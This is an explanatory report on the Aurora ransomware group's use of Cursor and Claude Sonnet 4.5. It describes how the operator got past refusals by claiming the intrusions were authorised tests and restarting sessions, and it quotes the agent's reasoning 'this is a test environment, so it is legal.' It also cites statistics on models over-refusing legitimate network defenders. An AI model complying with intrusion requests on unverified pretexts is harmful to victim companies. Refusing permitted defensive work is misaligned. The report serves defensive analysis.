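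It is unclear how much the false claim contributed each time the agent complied after first refusing. A model's answers vary between attempts, so the agent might have accepted some of these requests on a second attempt even without the claim. "Almost always" implies that the agent kept refusing at least one request, but Reuters does not report what the operator had asked for.

According to Markovic, Sophos found that the hackers described their break-ins as diagnostic testing or as authorised red-team work, in which specialists imitate real attackers for a client. Press accounts, such as Meduza's *Russian-speaking hackers breached seven companies by tricking the AI agent in Cursor* (2026), use "simulation" and "test" interchangeably, but a simulation takes place on a practice network, whereas a penetration test is done on a real company's network with its permission.

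The agent would need different evidence to recognize each story as false. If it opened a payroll file at Pellworth Pumps and found the salaries of 200 real people, it would have good reason to doubt that it was on a practice network. But the file would not be evidence against the claim that it was doing a penetration test, because an honest tester would find the same file.

### The agent's recorded reasoning

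The operator ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, according to *Hackers Used AI Assistant Cursor for Attacks on Corporate Networks*. Reuters quotes a passage from the logs in which the agent wrote, "This is a test environment, so it is legal." Gambit interprets the recorded reasoning as showing that the cover story overrode the agent's safeguards in real time.

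Max Gannon of the security firm Cofense said that the agent had convinced itself of the story and had even assumed that a test environment made the activity legal. That assumption has some basis, since breaking into a network is generally lawful if its owner has agreed to it, as in penetration testing. The agent's main mistake came earlier, when it treated the operator's statement as fact.

*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026), by the network company Cisco's threat research group Talos, analyses logs that malicious users of AI tools left behind. One log shows a model making a similar mistake in a case unrelated to ransomware. The model objected to a plan for mass emails because the recipients had never signed up for the service. When the sender asserted, without evidence, that they were former users, the model dropped its objection and made up an innocent explanation for why the names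 of the address lists pointed to other companies. It is unknown whether Aurora's agent explained away contrary evidence in the same way, since Reuters quotes only one line of its reasoning.

That line is also weaker evidence of cause than it appears, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its answer. The agent might have complied without the false claim. But the line fits what Sela said about the refusals, so the claim probably did influence the agent.

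### Why the agent could not check the claim

Suppose Carla, who runs Pellworth's IT department, hires a firm to test the network. The contract lists which machines the tester may attack, on which dates, and whom to call if something breaks. Carla wants to know what a thief could do with an employee's password, so she gives the tester a login like Anna's. The tester asks an agent what the account can open, has it search the shared folders for passwords and examine the certificate system, and tries to reach an account like Carla's. Aurora's operator asked for the same things, and the two conversations could be identical word for word.

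The difference is the contract, which the agent can't verify. It sees only the user's messages and the results of its own commands. If a user pastes a contract into the conversation, the agent can't phone Carla to check whether a criminal forged it.

An agent also can't tell from the network itself whether the user is authorized. Most companies use the same few ranges of internal addresses, so an address rarely shows who owns a machine. Active Directory may show that the network belongs to Pellworth, but penetration testers normally work on other companies' networks, so an agent should expect the user and the owner to be different.

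Human experts with more evidence can also have difficulty telling criminal hacking from legitimate security testing. In June 2026 Sophos described a laboratory in which hackers used AI agents to develop malware and test it against security software. Sophos found that the agents' instructions drew on articles by SpecterOps, a firm that imitates attackers for its clients. Sophos's investigators initially thought the laboratory might belong to a legitimate red team, according to SendTech Times. They changed their minds after finding logs that referred to a ransom note and to several organisations on a leak site.

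Other hackers had used this kind of pretext before Aurora. In August 2025, Google's threat researchers saw a hacker with links to China pose as a participant in a hacking contest to get advice from Google's Gemini model, according to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Pilling of Sophos says in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) that the red-team pretext had come up in a number of cases over the previous year, including attacks on government bodies in Mexico.

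### Signs for and against an honest test

Much of what the operator asked for could serve either an honest or a criminal purpose. The table combines Gambit's and Sophos's findings, so the orders in it may come from different sessions.

| What the operator did | Why an honest tester might do it | Why a criminal would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied a working login | The client provided it for the test | The criminal had already stolen or bought it |
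| Forbade the agent to lock users out | Lockouts disrupt the client's business | Lockouts alert the company |
| Asked for less noticeable methods | Some clients want to learn whether their staff detect an attack | The attack fails if the staff detect it |
| Asked for any administrator account | Reaching one is a common goal of a test | The criminal needs one to stop the whole company |
| Asked for the location of backup servers | The client may want to know if its backups are safe | The criminal wants to prevent recovery |
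| Wrote in Russian | Many honest testers speak Russian | Aurora's operator speaks Russian |

The interest in backups is the most suspicious item. CloudSEK treats checking logins for backup systems as a classic sign that encryption is coming, but a careful client would want a tester to look at the backups for that reason. The request for less noticeable methods is also slight evidence of crime, because many ordinary tests make no attempt at secrecy.

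The orders that the press quotes contain no client's name, no dates and no limits on which machines the agent could attack. An honest tester needs these limits because straying onto the wrong machine may be a crime. Gambit quotes the order "Find any working passwords," which sounds like it came from someone without such limits. But testers who know their limits may not bother to explain them to a tool. The agent could easily have asked what the limits were. A liar can invent an answer within a minute, but the question might still have helped, because a later request might contradict the answer.

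The decisive evidence was outside the operator's conversations with the agent. The operator avoided targets in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a habit that a testing contract would not obviously explain. The operator's server also held Aurora's encryption program, which contained the ransom note. If Cursor ran on that server, the agent might have been able to open the file, but nothing published suggests that it did. Honest customers would object to an agent that searched their computers for signs of crime.

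Ten organisations in just under seven weeks would be a heavy workload for a single penetration tester. A company that monitors all the sessions on an account could notice this, but the agent couldn't, because each session showed it only one network at a time.

Even a fairly good warning sign would mostly flag honest people, because criminals are presumably a small minority of those who claim to be testers. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people tell an agent that they have permission to test a network, and ten of them are lying. If 80% of the liars and 20% of the honest testers ask about backups, that makes eight criminals and 198 honest testers. An agent that refused them all would turn away about 25 honest testers for every criminal. Among people who show a sign that is equally common in both groups, as avoiding lockouts may be, the share of criminals would still be 1%. The agent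 might still be right to refuse everyone who asks about backups, since one ransomware attack can cause far more harm than 25 refusals.

### What strict safeguards cost defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse people who are defending a network. The study used 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was therefore legitimate. The researchers used software to search the answers for typical refusal phrases and also counted evasive or uselessly general answers as refusals.

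The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. Refusal rates were highest for some of the most useful defensive work, at 43.8% for requests for help making systems more secure and 34.3% for requests to analyse malicious software. The models refused none of the requests to analyse logs.

| Requests compared | Refused with this feature | Refused without it |
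|---|---|---|
| Contains words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| States that the user is a defender or has permission | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| States this, among requests that contain attack-related words | 50.0% | 28.7% |

The second row seems to contradict Aurora's sessions. In the competition, students who said they had permission got more refusals, whereas Aurora's operator overcame refusals with the same kind of claim. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate such claims with attempts to deceive them.

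The evidence for this effect is weaker than the size of the study suggests. The published percentages imply that only somewhat more than a hundred conversations contained such a statement, and that the 50% figure is based on about ten. Students may also have been more likely to mention their permission when they asked for something sensitive. To address this, the researchers removed the statements from refused requests and tried again, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. That is better evidence, though part of the fall may be chance, because models sometimes accept a request they refused before.

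The two findings can also both be true. Even in the competition, the models answered nearly four in five requests that came with a statement of permission. A criminal can try again after a refusal, as Aurora's operator did, but a defender in the middle of an attack loses time with each refusal. Making a model more suspicious of such statements could therefore hinder defenders considerably while only slowing criminals down.

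### What a model should do with an unverified claim

Talos found that simply claiming to have permission was usually enough to get a model to comply, on every model and platform in its logs. It describes the central difficulty as supporting legitimate testing and research without also helping criminals. Refusals did little to stop users. In one case a model began to object only after it had built the attack tool, and in another the user switched to a model without safeguards.

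However, neither Talos nor Gambit can show how often safeguards succeed, because both studied logs from people who kept using AI for malicious work. Someone who gave up after a refusal would leave a shorter log or none at all, so the logs probably make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should ignore the stated purpose of a request. They gave three leading models two requests that had different introductions but asked for the same actions, including collecting files with passwords from a company's cloud storage and deleting the records of that access. All three models refused one version and complied with the other.

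Linder and colleagues would instead judge each request by five properties: how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise it takes, how much the request could help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. Security experts rated the cloud-storage request as a meaningful contribution to an attack with moderate potential for harm, unusual in honest work and of limited use for defence. A developer could reasonably have its model refuse the request, whatever the user said about a test.

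This approach would probably have stopped some steps in Aurora's sessions and allowed others. Administrators often need to know what an account like Anna's can do, so a model should usually answer that question. Obtaining a certificate that identifies its holder as Carla is much closer to a completed attack, and far fewer people have an honest reason to ask for it. The operator's claim that this was a simulation would not have affected either decision.

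Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is weak against an attacker who divides an attack into small requests, each of which contributes little. Aurora's operator did give the agent many separate tasks. They therefore want developers to combine the framework with controls that assess many requests together. The framework also relies on expert judgement and leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

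Judging requests by their content also means that a tester with a signed contract gets the same answer as a thief. Campbell and colleagues instead want models to take authorisation into account, and they point out that in professional security work it is explicit and open to audit. A sentence typed into a chat is neither, so their proposal depends on someone establishing outside the conversation who the user is and what that person may do, for example through identity checks. For requests from strangers, judging the content is the safer policy, even though it will turn away some honest testers.

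### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models

The logs show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised certain requests as harmful or illegal and refused them, but that an unsupported statement could defeat this protection. They don't show how Sonnet 4.5 compares with other models, because nobody made the same requests to a different model under the same conditions.

The results from the student competition don't fill this gap. All three models date from 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than a year older than Sonnet 4.5. The three models also answered single questions, while Aurora's agent worked through long sessions with tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the largest share of legitimate requests, but this doesn't show how well it or its successors resist false ones.

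Sophos's findings suggest that the problem extended beyond Anthropic's models. The hackers also used several others, and Markovic reports that they relied on the testing pretext to get around their AI tools' safeguards. Sophos did not publish refusal rates for each model, so one may have refused more often than the others.

A more capable model would not necessarily be harder to deceive. It might detect more contradictions, such as real employees' documents on a supposed practice network, and ask better questions about the limits of a test. But if a criminal told a consistent story about a penetration test, the model would have no contradiction to detect, and it still could not check whether the company had agreed to the test.

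## What happened to the victims

Reuters identified six companies from the chats, and Satter names four of them: Christeyns, which makes hygiene and cleaning products in Ghent, Belgium; Teckentrup, a German garage door maker; the Helideck Certification Agency in Scotland, which vets helicopter landing sites; and Bayou Title, which sells title insurance in Louisiana. The other two are an Argentine distributor of medicines and an Italian manufacturer. Reuters counted at least seven victims, so at least one remains unidentified.

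None of the six companies answered Reuters. One of them, Christeyns, has since given its own account in *Statement regarding recent reporting on May 2026 cyber incident*. Aurora publicly listed Bayou Title, and almost everything known about the attacks on the other four comes from the attackers' logs.

| Company | Access | Data theft | Encryption | Extortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christeyns | The company confirms a break-in with stolen credentials | Investigators found no evidence | Investigators found no evidence | The company says it received no demand |
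| Teckentrup | Reuters reports a breach; the agent found a vulnerable machine | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Helideck Certification Agency | Reuters reports a breach, without details | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Bayou Title | Reuters reports a breach, without details | Aurora claims a large theft | Not known | Aurora listed the company in April |
| Argentine distributor | The agent reported a working VPN connection | Not known | Not known | Not known |
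| Italian manufacturer | Reuters reports a breach, without details | Not known | Not known | Not known |

### Christeyns

Christeyns says its security monitoring detected an attacker in part of its network in mid-May 2026. The attacker had logged in with stolen credentials. Christeyns cut off the access, blocked the accounts, changed their passwords and hired outside specialists to investigate. The specialists found no evidence that the attacker had taken data or run ransomware. The company says its business continued without disruption and that it paid no ransom.

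The statement is the only victim's account of these break-ins, and it agrees with the attackers' files. Mid-May falls within the six weeks of recorded chats, and the stolen login matches Gambit's finding that the operator had a way in before using the agent. Christeyns does not mention AI, but its own records might not have shown whether a person or an agent typed the commands.

A company in this position wants to reassure its customers, so some parts of the statement deserve more trust than others. Christeyns would know whether its factories had stopped or a ransom demand had arrived. Ruling out that anyone copied files is harder, because investigators depend on the available network records. However, Ransomware.live's list of Aurora's victims did not include Christeyns at the end of October, more than five months after the break-in. In the public cases that CloudSEK studied, Aurora listed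 the victim within a couple of months. If the group had stolen anything valuable from Christeyns, it would probably have used it by then.

If the statement is accurate, Reuters's count of seven includes an attack that the victim stopped before it caused much damage.

### Teckentrup, the Helideck agency and the two unnamed companies

Nobody has published what happened at Teckentrup after the agent found a vulnerable machine there. Even less is known about the Helideck Certification Agency, whose work concerns the safety of helicopter landings. Nothing published suggests that the attackers interfered with its inspections or certificates.

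Neither company appeared by name in the entries visible on Ransomware.live in late October. This is weak evidence about what happened to them, because the tracker had blanked out several names and cut most descriptions short. One entry from June describes a family-owned German manufacturer of windows, doors and façades, but that could fit many firms, and nothing connects the entry with Teckentrup.

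The Argentine company would be just as easy to misidentify. IntelFusions' *Drugmaker Roemmers tops a week of health leak-site claims* (2026) reported that on 1 October Aurora claimed to have stolen data from Laboratorios Roemmers, an Argentine drugmaker. The group advertised 82 GB of drug formulas and employees' medical records, including which employees had received psychiatric medication at work. IntelFusions found no confirmation from Roemmers.

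Roemmers is probably not the Argentine victim that Reuters described as a distributor. Roemmers manufactures medicines, and Aurora claimed it as a victim more than four months after the recorded chats ended, a much longer delay than in any of CloudSEK's public cases. If they are different companies, the distributor had most likely not appeared on the leak site by early October. IntelFusions counted only two South American victims among Aurora's claims, and the one besides Roemmers seems to be a Peruvian fuel company.

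Aurora also listed an Italian manufacturer of aluminium products in late October. Italy has many manufacturers, so the listing is no reason to think this was the manufacturer mentioned in the chats.

### Bayou Title

A title insurance company checks who owns a property before a sale and insures the buyer or lender against mistakes in that check. Bayou Title also handles closings, the meetings where money and ownership change hands, so it collects Social Security numbers, identity documents and financial details from people who may deal with it only once.

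Aurora's description of what it took appears in ransomware.live's *Bayou Title, Inc* (2026) and in DeXpose's *Aurora Ransomware Group Targets Bayou Title, Inc*. According to the group, the data covers more than twenty years and includes:

- between 70,000 and more than 100,000 Social Security numbers, with names, addresses and sale proceeds, from property sales at all 19 offices in 2018 to 2020
- payroll databases with the bank details of current and former employees
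- 103 GB of documents on the ownership of properties, in about 34,000 files
- 44 GB of complete files from closings in 2012, 2013 and 2019
- wills and other confidential legal documents.

DeXpose, which sells monitoring services, writes that the breach "exposed" this data, but the only evidence it gives is Aurora's own text. The tracker copied the same text, so both pages rely on a single source, Aurora, which was trying to frighten the company into paying.

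The numbers are possible. If 70,000 to 100,000 people were spread over three years of about 250 working days each, each of the 19 offices would have had five to seven sellers a day. That is high but believable for a company that advertises itself as the largest of its kind in the state, especially as many homes have two owners. The property documents would average about 3 MB each, a normal size for scanned pages. The list of particular years and record types reads as if someone had looked through real files, though a liar could also have invented plausible numbers.

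The listing is also poor evidence of when the break-in happened. Ransomware.live gives 29 April both as the day it discovered the listing and as the estimated date of the attack. Aurora must have copied the data before describing it, so the estimated attack date is probably a placeholder. The tracker recorded its first seven Aurora victims that day, which suggests that it had only just found the group's site and that Aurora may have posted the listing earlier.

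By 30 April, lawyers were looking for people whose data the attackers might have taken. *Bayou Title Data Breach* (2026), a page on a class-action website, invited them to help investigate whether a lawsuit was possible. It called the breach "potential" and did not announce a suit. Law firms often publish such appeals soon after a leak-site listing, so the page is not independent evidence of the theft.

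Louisiana law generally requires a company to notify residents if an intruder obtains their names and Social Security numbers. If Aurora's claim is true, Bayou Title should have sent many of these notices. The press has not reported any notice, lawsuit or regulator's filing, although a state's breach records could contain one. Aurora mentioned only stolen data in its listing, so it is unknown whether the attackers encrypted anything at Bayou Title. The company probably had not paid when Aurora posted the listing, since a listing usually follows a failed ransom demand.

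### What the encryption software does

According to Vali Cyber, Aurora's encryption software scrambles a victim's files with a fast method, then encrypts the keys with a second, much slower one. Only a private key held by the criminals can decrypt those keys. If they attacked Pellworth Pumps, the company's technicians couldn't restore any files by studying the program, even if they had a complete copy.

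CloudSEK recovered a key from the program that gave it access to a ransom negotiation, but it does not say that the key unlocks any victim's files. Victims are unlikely to recover their files by guessing the encryption keys. The Linux version checks whether the computer can supply enough randomness to create unpredictable keys, and logs a warning if it can't.

The program can make a file unusable by encrypting only part of it. By default, it sets the share to encrypt based partly on the file's size. Encrypting less of each file lets the program finish sooner, which leaves staff less time to notice the attack and disconnect machines. If it encrypts a fifth of Pellworth's accounting database, the accounting software will probably fail to open any of it. Specialists can sometimes recover pieces from the unencrypted part, but the company can't use those pieces to send invoices.

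On a Windows computer, the program also deletes the backup copies of files that Windows keeps and turns off the feature that returns the computer to an earlier state. The company then has to rely on backups stored elsewhere to recover its files.

The Linux version can do more damage with less work, because it can attack the host, the physical server that runs a company's virtual machines. On Pellworth's host, the mail, accounting and file servers are each stored as a few very large files. Encrypting those files disables all three servers, so an attacker doesn't have to break into each one. Security software inside the virtual machines can't help, because it stops running when they do.

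Aurora's program shuts the virtual machines down before encrypting them, and the shutdown alone can stop the business. If Pellworth's host also ran the domain controllers, as hosts do in many companies, employees would lose access to most other systems as well as their mail and shared files. The factory's machines might stop within hours even if they were undamaged, because nobody could see which pumps to build or where to send them. An administrator who connected to the host to find out what had happened would see the ransom demand on the login screen.

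This approach predates Aurora's attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, calls systems that run virtual machines prime targets for ransomware. It mentions reports linking another group, DragonForce, to several such attacks, including the one on the British retailer Marks & Spencer.

It is less clear whether any break-in in the recorded Cursor sessions ended this way. Vali Cyber describes an attack in which the operator explored the victim's network with the agent's help, found the virtual-machine servers and then ran the encryption program by hand. It dates this attack to August, after the recorded sessions, but its profile draws largely on other firms' reports and press coverage, so August may be when those reports came out. Vali Cyber does not name the victim, so its account doesn't fill any of the gaps in the table of six companies.

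### The ransom payments

Aurora's victims pay in bitcoin, whose public ledger records the amount of each transaction and the addresses involved, but no names. Investigators start from an address they can connect with a crime and follow the money from there. CloudSEK got such an address from the negotiation it read, in which the victim agreed to a settlement and the operator gave a payment address. CloudSEK promises never to name this victim.

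The operator's wallet held 7 bitcoin when CloudSEK examined it, worth $490,000 at an illustrative price of $70,000 per bitcoin. CloudSEK thinks the balance more likely came from several victims than from one. The balance alone doesn't show this, because a single medium-sized company could pay a ransom of that size. CloudSEK didn't publish the amount agreed in the settlement, but it had read the settlement and may have known that the sum was much smaller. The operator's total income may have been higher than the balance, which excludes any money already moved out of the wallet.

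CloudSEK and TRM Labs then looked more widely at Aurora's payments and identified two confirmed payments by victims and two more that looked like payments by other victims. The money from different victims started on separate paths, but much of it later met at two large collection points before moving towards the addresses where the criminals cashed out. One payment instead passed through a long series of addresses, losing a small amount at each. CloudSEK has "high-moderate" confidence that the payments belong to one laundering network.

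CloudSEK traced ransom splits ranging from 21/79 to 46/54, but does not say whether the affiliate or the group received the larger share. An affiliate might have kept as little as 2.1 or as much as 7.9 bitcoin from a ransom of 10. The figures therefore can't show how profitable it was to be an Aurora affiliate, or how much the operator who used Cursor earned.

The traced payments don't show that any of the seven companies paid. They come from Aurora's victims in general, and some may be from attacks by other affiliates in which nobody used an AI agent. Christeyns denies paying, and Bayou Title's appearance on the leak site suggests that it refused, at least at first. Whether the other companies paid is unknown. Aurora hasn't visibly listed them, but that doesn't show that they paid, because Christeyns isn't listed either and says it never received a demand.

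### What the leak site leaves out

CloudSEK calculates that about one in five of the operator's confirmed victims, four of just over twenty, had appeared on the leak site. The proportion is similar in Reuters's smaller group, where one of six identified companies had a visible listing, but the two groups probably overlap and so are not independent evidence.

Ransomware.live had listed 55 Aurora victims by late October. If one in five victims was listed, as with this affiliate, that would mean 275 break-ins, but other affiliates may work differently. Even if this affiliate's victims were a random sample of all Aurora's victims, four listed out of twenty would be compatible with a true share of about 6% to 44%. The 55 listings could then represent as few as 125 break-ins or more than 900.

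If only the seventeen organisations where the operator gained more serious access count as victims, Aurora listed about 24% of them, assuming that all four listed victims were among the seventeen. The share listed may also have risen since August, because Aurora could still have been bargaining with the latest victims when CloudSEK published. If Aurora had listed three more of the twenty by October, the share would be 35%.

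The multiplier is very uncertain, but public counts based on leak sites are clearly too low. Leak sites leave out companies that paid quickly and companies that, like Christeyns, stopped the attack in time, so the counts miss some of the worst and best outcomes for victims.

The listings can also be wrong. H-ISAC, a health-sector security organisation, warns in its *Ransomware Data Leak Sites Report* (2025), a daily list for members, that criminals sometimes name the wrong victim. H-ISAC passes on their claims without checking them. A count may therefore include a company that nobody attacked, although for Aurora the unlisted victims probably outnumber any false ones.

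These gaps also make trends hard to interpret. Suppose criminals send ransom demands to 100 companies each month. If 50 pay, the other 50 may appear on leak sites. If only 25 pay, the number of listings may rise to 75, even though the criminals attacked no more companies than before.

Ransomware.live recorded 15 new listings of Aurora victims in October, up to the 28th, and six in September, an increase of 150%. The tracker displays an increase of 275%, apparently because it assigns two of the September listings to August, when it estimates the attacks took place. Neither percentage shows whether Aurora broke into more companies in October or whether more of its earlier victims had refused to pay.

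## How Cursor, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI responded

Reuters asked Cursor, SpaceX and Anthropic for comment on the Aurora case in August, and none of them replied, according to the article that Ya Libnan reprints. No later statement about it by Cursor or SpaceX has surfaced. Cursor's November post about its own security covers a different matter, and the press reports on its new name and its dispute with OpenAI do not mention Aurora. The companies may still have acted without saying so, since closing a hacker's account takes minutes and a company gains little by announcing that the hacker had one.

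SpaceX did not yet own Cursor during the recorded sessions, but it had already absorbed Musk's AI company xAI in February (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Sophos later found traces of xAI models in its evidence on the hackers, so SpaceX may have supplied Aurora with a model before it owned Cursor. OpenAI has no known part in the attacks.

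### Anthropic's threat report

On 10 September, two weeks after the Reuters article, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on criminals and others who had misused Claude. It covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations. Anthropic writes that it used each case to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other companies. It also banned the accounts in each case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

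Aurora's sessions fall within that period and used a model from the Sonnet family, one of the three in the report. Much other misuse would also fit that description, so the match does not establish that Anthropic caught Aurora. If Anthropic did ban the hackers, they could have continued with the other companies' models they also used.

Anthropic said it had "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services," according to WDBO. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it chose which cases to describe. Its report is good evidence that Anthropic finds and bans some hackers, but it cannot show what fraction of them the company finds.

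### OpenAI's notice to SpaceX

On 28 August, one day after the Reuters article, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. The notice, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, does not mention Aurora or give the hacking as a reason. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Its examples were Twitter, which broke an agreement with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and xAI, which had violated OpenAI's terms of service, as Musk admitted under oath in 2026.

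The purchase also explains the timing of the cancellation. SpaceX had completed its $60 billion takeover of Anysphere on 14 August, and OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel only for a limited time after a change of owner. In the notice, OpenAI also says it has a new level of accountability for how customers use Astra, then its next model, and links to a page about critical cyber capabilities. A general worry about hacking may have contributed to the decision, but no evidence links the decision to the ransomware group, which used a competitor's model.

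OpenAI extended the 12 November deadline for ending access to its models when it arrived, and on 2 December announced a new agreement with SpaceX. According to Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

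OpenAI has said little about what these protections are. The reference to outputs suggests they are at least partly meant to stop SpaceX from training its own models on OpenAI's answers, a practice Musk had admitted to. Such a rule would not stop a hacker with a Cursor subscription. The agreement also gives Cursor's customers OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, which OpenAI had said in August it would withhold.

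SpaceX renamed Cursor as Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), the editor keeps Cursor's agent software, which SpaceX's separate coding tool for the terminal now also uses. A later version of the software that carried out Aurora's commands is therefore still on sale in more than one product.

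On 13 November, Cursor described a separate security incident in which an attacker stole data from the company and planted a malicious add-on in its marketplace.

### Why Anthropic stayed

Anthropic continued to supply Claude, and its co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. IDC (2026), an outside market research firm, thinks Anthropic's access to SpaceX's computers is a plausible reason for this. Anthropic also earns money when Cursor's customers use Claude, which gave it another commercial motive.

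Anthropic has restricted a coding product before. In 2025 it sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, a competitor of Cursor (Channel Insider, *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*, 2026). In both disputes, the model provider used its strongest means of pressure because of who owned the product or might soon own it, not because of what customers did with the models.

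Withdrawing a model would be a poor response to Aurora. Every honest developer who used Claude in Cursor would lose it, while the operator could switch to another model there. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of user traffic, so most of Cursor's customers were already using other models.

### What each company can see

The model writes the agent's commands and Cursor's software runs them, so the text of a session passes through the systems of both Cursor and the model's provider. If Aurora's operator asks what Anna's account at Pellworth Pumps can open, either company could notice that someone is exploring Pellworth's network.

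When a customer picks a model from Cursor's menu, the company that provides the model has Cursor as its customer. Unless Cursor attaches an identifier to each request, the provider may be unable to tell the operator's requests from those of other users. Customers can also connect an API key, a code that links their requests to their own account with the provider, which then deals with them directly. But several of Cursor's features work only through Cursor's own connection to the models (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*). None of the investigators has said whether Aurora used Cursor's connection or its own API key.

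The table shows the likely position for a model picked from the menu. Individual contracts may change it.

| Information | Product maker (Cursor) | Model provider (such as Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| The user's account, payment details and login addresses | Yes | Only if Cursor passes them on |
| Instructions, commands and results in a session | Yes | Yes, if its model ran the session |
| The same user's earlier sessions | Yes, if it stored them | Only if it can tell users apart |
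| The same user's sessions with other providers' models | Yes, if it stored them | No |
| Whether the network's owner agreed to a test | No | No |

The difference mattered because, as Sela told Reuters, the hacker responded to refusals by restarting the dialogue and stressing again that the hack was a test. A model in a new conversation normally has no record of having refused the same request earlier. Cursor could have noticed an account repeating a refused request, but Anthropic could have done so only if it knew that both conversations came from the same user. Once the hackers added models from other companies, no single model provider could see all their work.

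Cursor could have searched afterwards only the records it had kept. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* partly shows what these were by listing what the attacker copied. The stolen data included records of agent sessions, mostly from 2025, from users who had not switched on Cursor's Privacy Mode. Cursor had permission to use these records for training models, and had shared them with an outside firm, Fireworks, whose computers also ran some of Cursor's models. The attacker also found summaries of some agent conversations in Cursor's internal tools.

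So Cursor kept some sessions in a form that it, and in some cases a third company, could have searched for signs of hacking. Whether it kept any of Aurora's sessions is unknown. A criminal could turn on Privacy Mode, which many businesses presumably use to protect their code.

The contracts between the companies could settle which of them must monitor for hackers. OpenAI says it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners to ensure that they comply with its terms and that the integration is safe "at scale". It does not say whether a partner must identify users, report suspected hackers or close their accounts within a certain time. A clause assigning responsibility for monitoring could have made more difference in Aurora's case than another clause forbidding break-ins, which were already crimes. Without such a clause, Cursor might assume that Anthropic's systems will catch a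 hacker, while Anthropic assumes that Cursor knows its own customers.

### Account bans and automatic screening

Banning an account is the simplest measure, but it can fail if the hacker opens another one. Briefly's *Crims laud Claude, use Anthropic's AI to plant ransomware*, a repost of a news article about an earlier Anthropic report, compares bans to a game of Whack-a-Mole that has not stopped abuse on other large platforms. A ban in the middle of an attack still sets the hacker back, because the agent may lose the context of its work and the hacker has to find a new way to pay.

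To find accounts to ban among a very large number of honest ones, companies use classifiers, programs that read conversations and estimate how likely each is to involve misuse. Anthropic built an automated screening tool after a criminal used Claude Code for extortion in 2025, according to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*, which adds that the company did not explain how its detection method worked. Secrecy makes sense because a hacker who knew the method could avoid it, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the tool. The article that Briefly reposts describes classifiers as more promising than bans and predicts that attackers will adapt to them.

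Even a mediocre classifier can be useful if a company adds up its results for each account as well as checking single conversations. Suppose, as an invented example, that a product has 100,000 honest users with ten sessions each, and a classifier wrongly flags one honest session in a thousand. It would flag about 1,000 honest users at least once, far too many to ban. If the errors are independent, only about four or five honest users would be flagged two or more times. A hacker who also runs ten sessions, each with a 50% chance of detection, would be flagged at least twice about 99% of the time.

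The calculation makes the method look better than it is, for two reasons. Errors are not really independent, because a professional penetration tester does suspicious-looking work every day and would collect flags as quickly as Aurora's operator. Hackers can also spread their work over ten accounts, so that none reaches two flags. The first problem requires some way to recognise honest testers, and the second requires making new accounts harder to get.

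### Identity checks and shared warnings

Identity checks could help with both. A provider could ask people who want help with attack techniques to prove who they are and where they work, and refuse to help anyone who doesn't. The tester Carla hires at Pellworth would go through the check once and then work without constant refusals. Aurora's operator would need a convincing false identity or a real tester's account.

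A group that relies on stolen logins could realistically steal a verified tester's account. The check would also confirm only the tester's identity, so a verified tester could still attack a company that never hired them, and the provider would have no contract to compare with the session. But the provider could give the police a name, which would deter most people who have a career to lose. The check would burden students, hobbyists and small firms, who have honest reasons to study attacks but may lack an employer to vouch for them.

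Gambit and CloudSEK published network addresses that Aurora had used, and Cursor could compare these with the addresses from which its customers had logged in. A match would give Cursor a short list of accounts to examine, but it would not prove guilt, because different people may rent the same server at different times. Cursor could then tell Anthropic and the other providers which requests came from those accounts.

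Public reports are too slow to stop an attack in progress. The last chat that Reuters dated took place on 21 May, and Gambit and CloudSEK published 98 days later. Anthropic's September report also describes cases going back to the previous December. Private warnings can be faster, and Anthropic says it sends them where appropriate. The number of warnings it sent, or whether any reached a victim in time, would be a better measure of this practice than the number of cases in a report.

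No published figure shows how well any of these measures work against criminals in coding tools. Anthropic's report has the opposite gap from Gambit's logs, because it describes only operations that the company stopped. Stopping 50 operations would be an excellent result out of 55 but a poor one out of 5,000, and Anthropic itself may not know how many there were. Companies could test their monitoring by hiring people to run realistic but harmless attacks through ordinary accounts, without warning the monitoring staff, and publishing how many the staff caught and how long they took.

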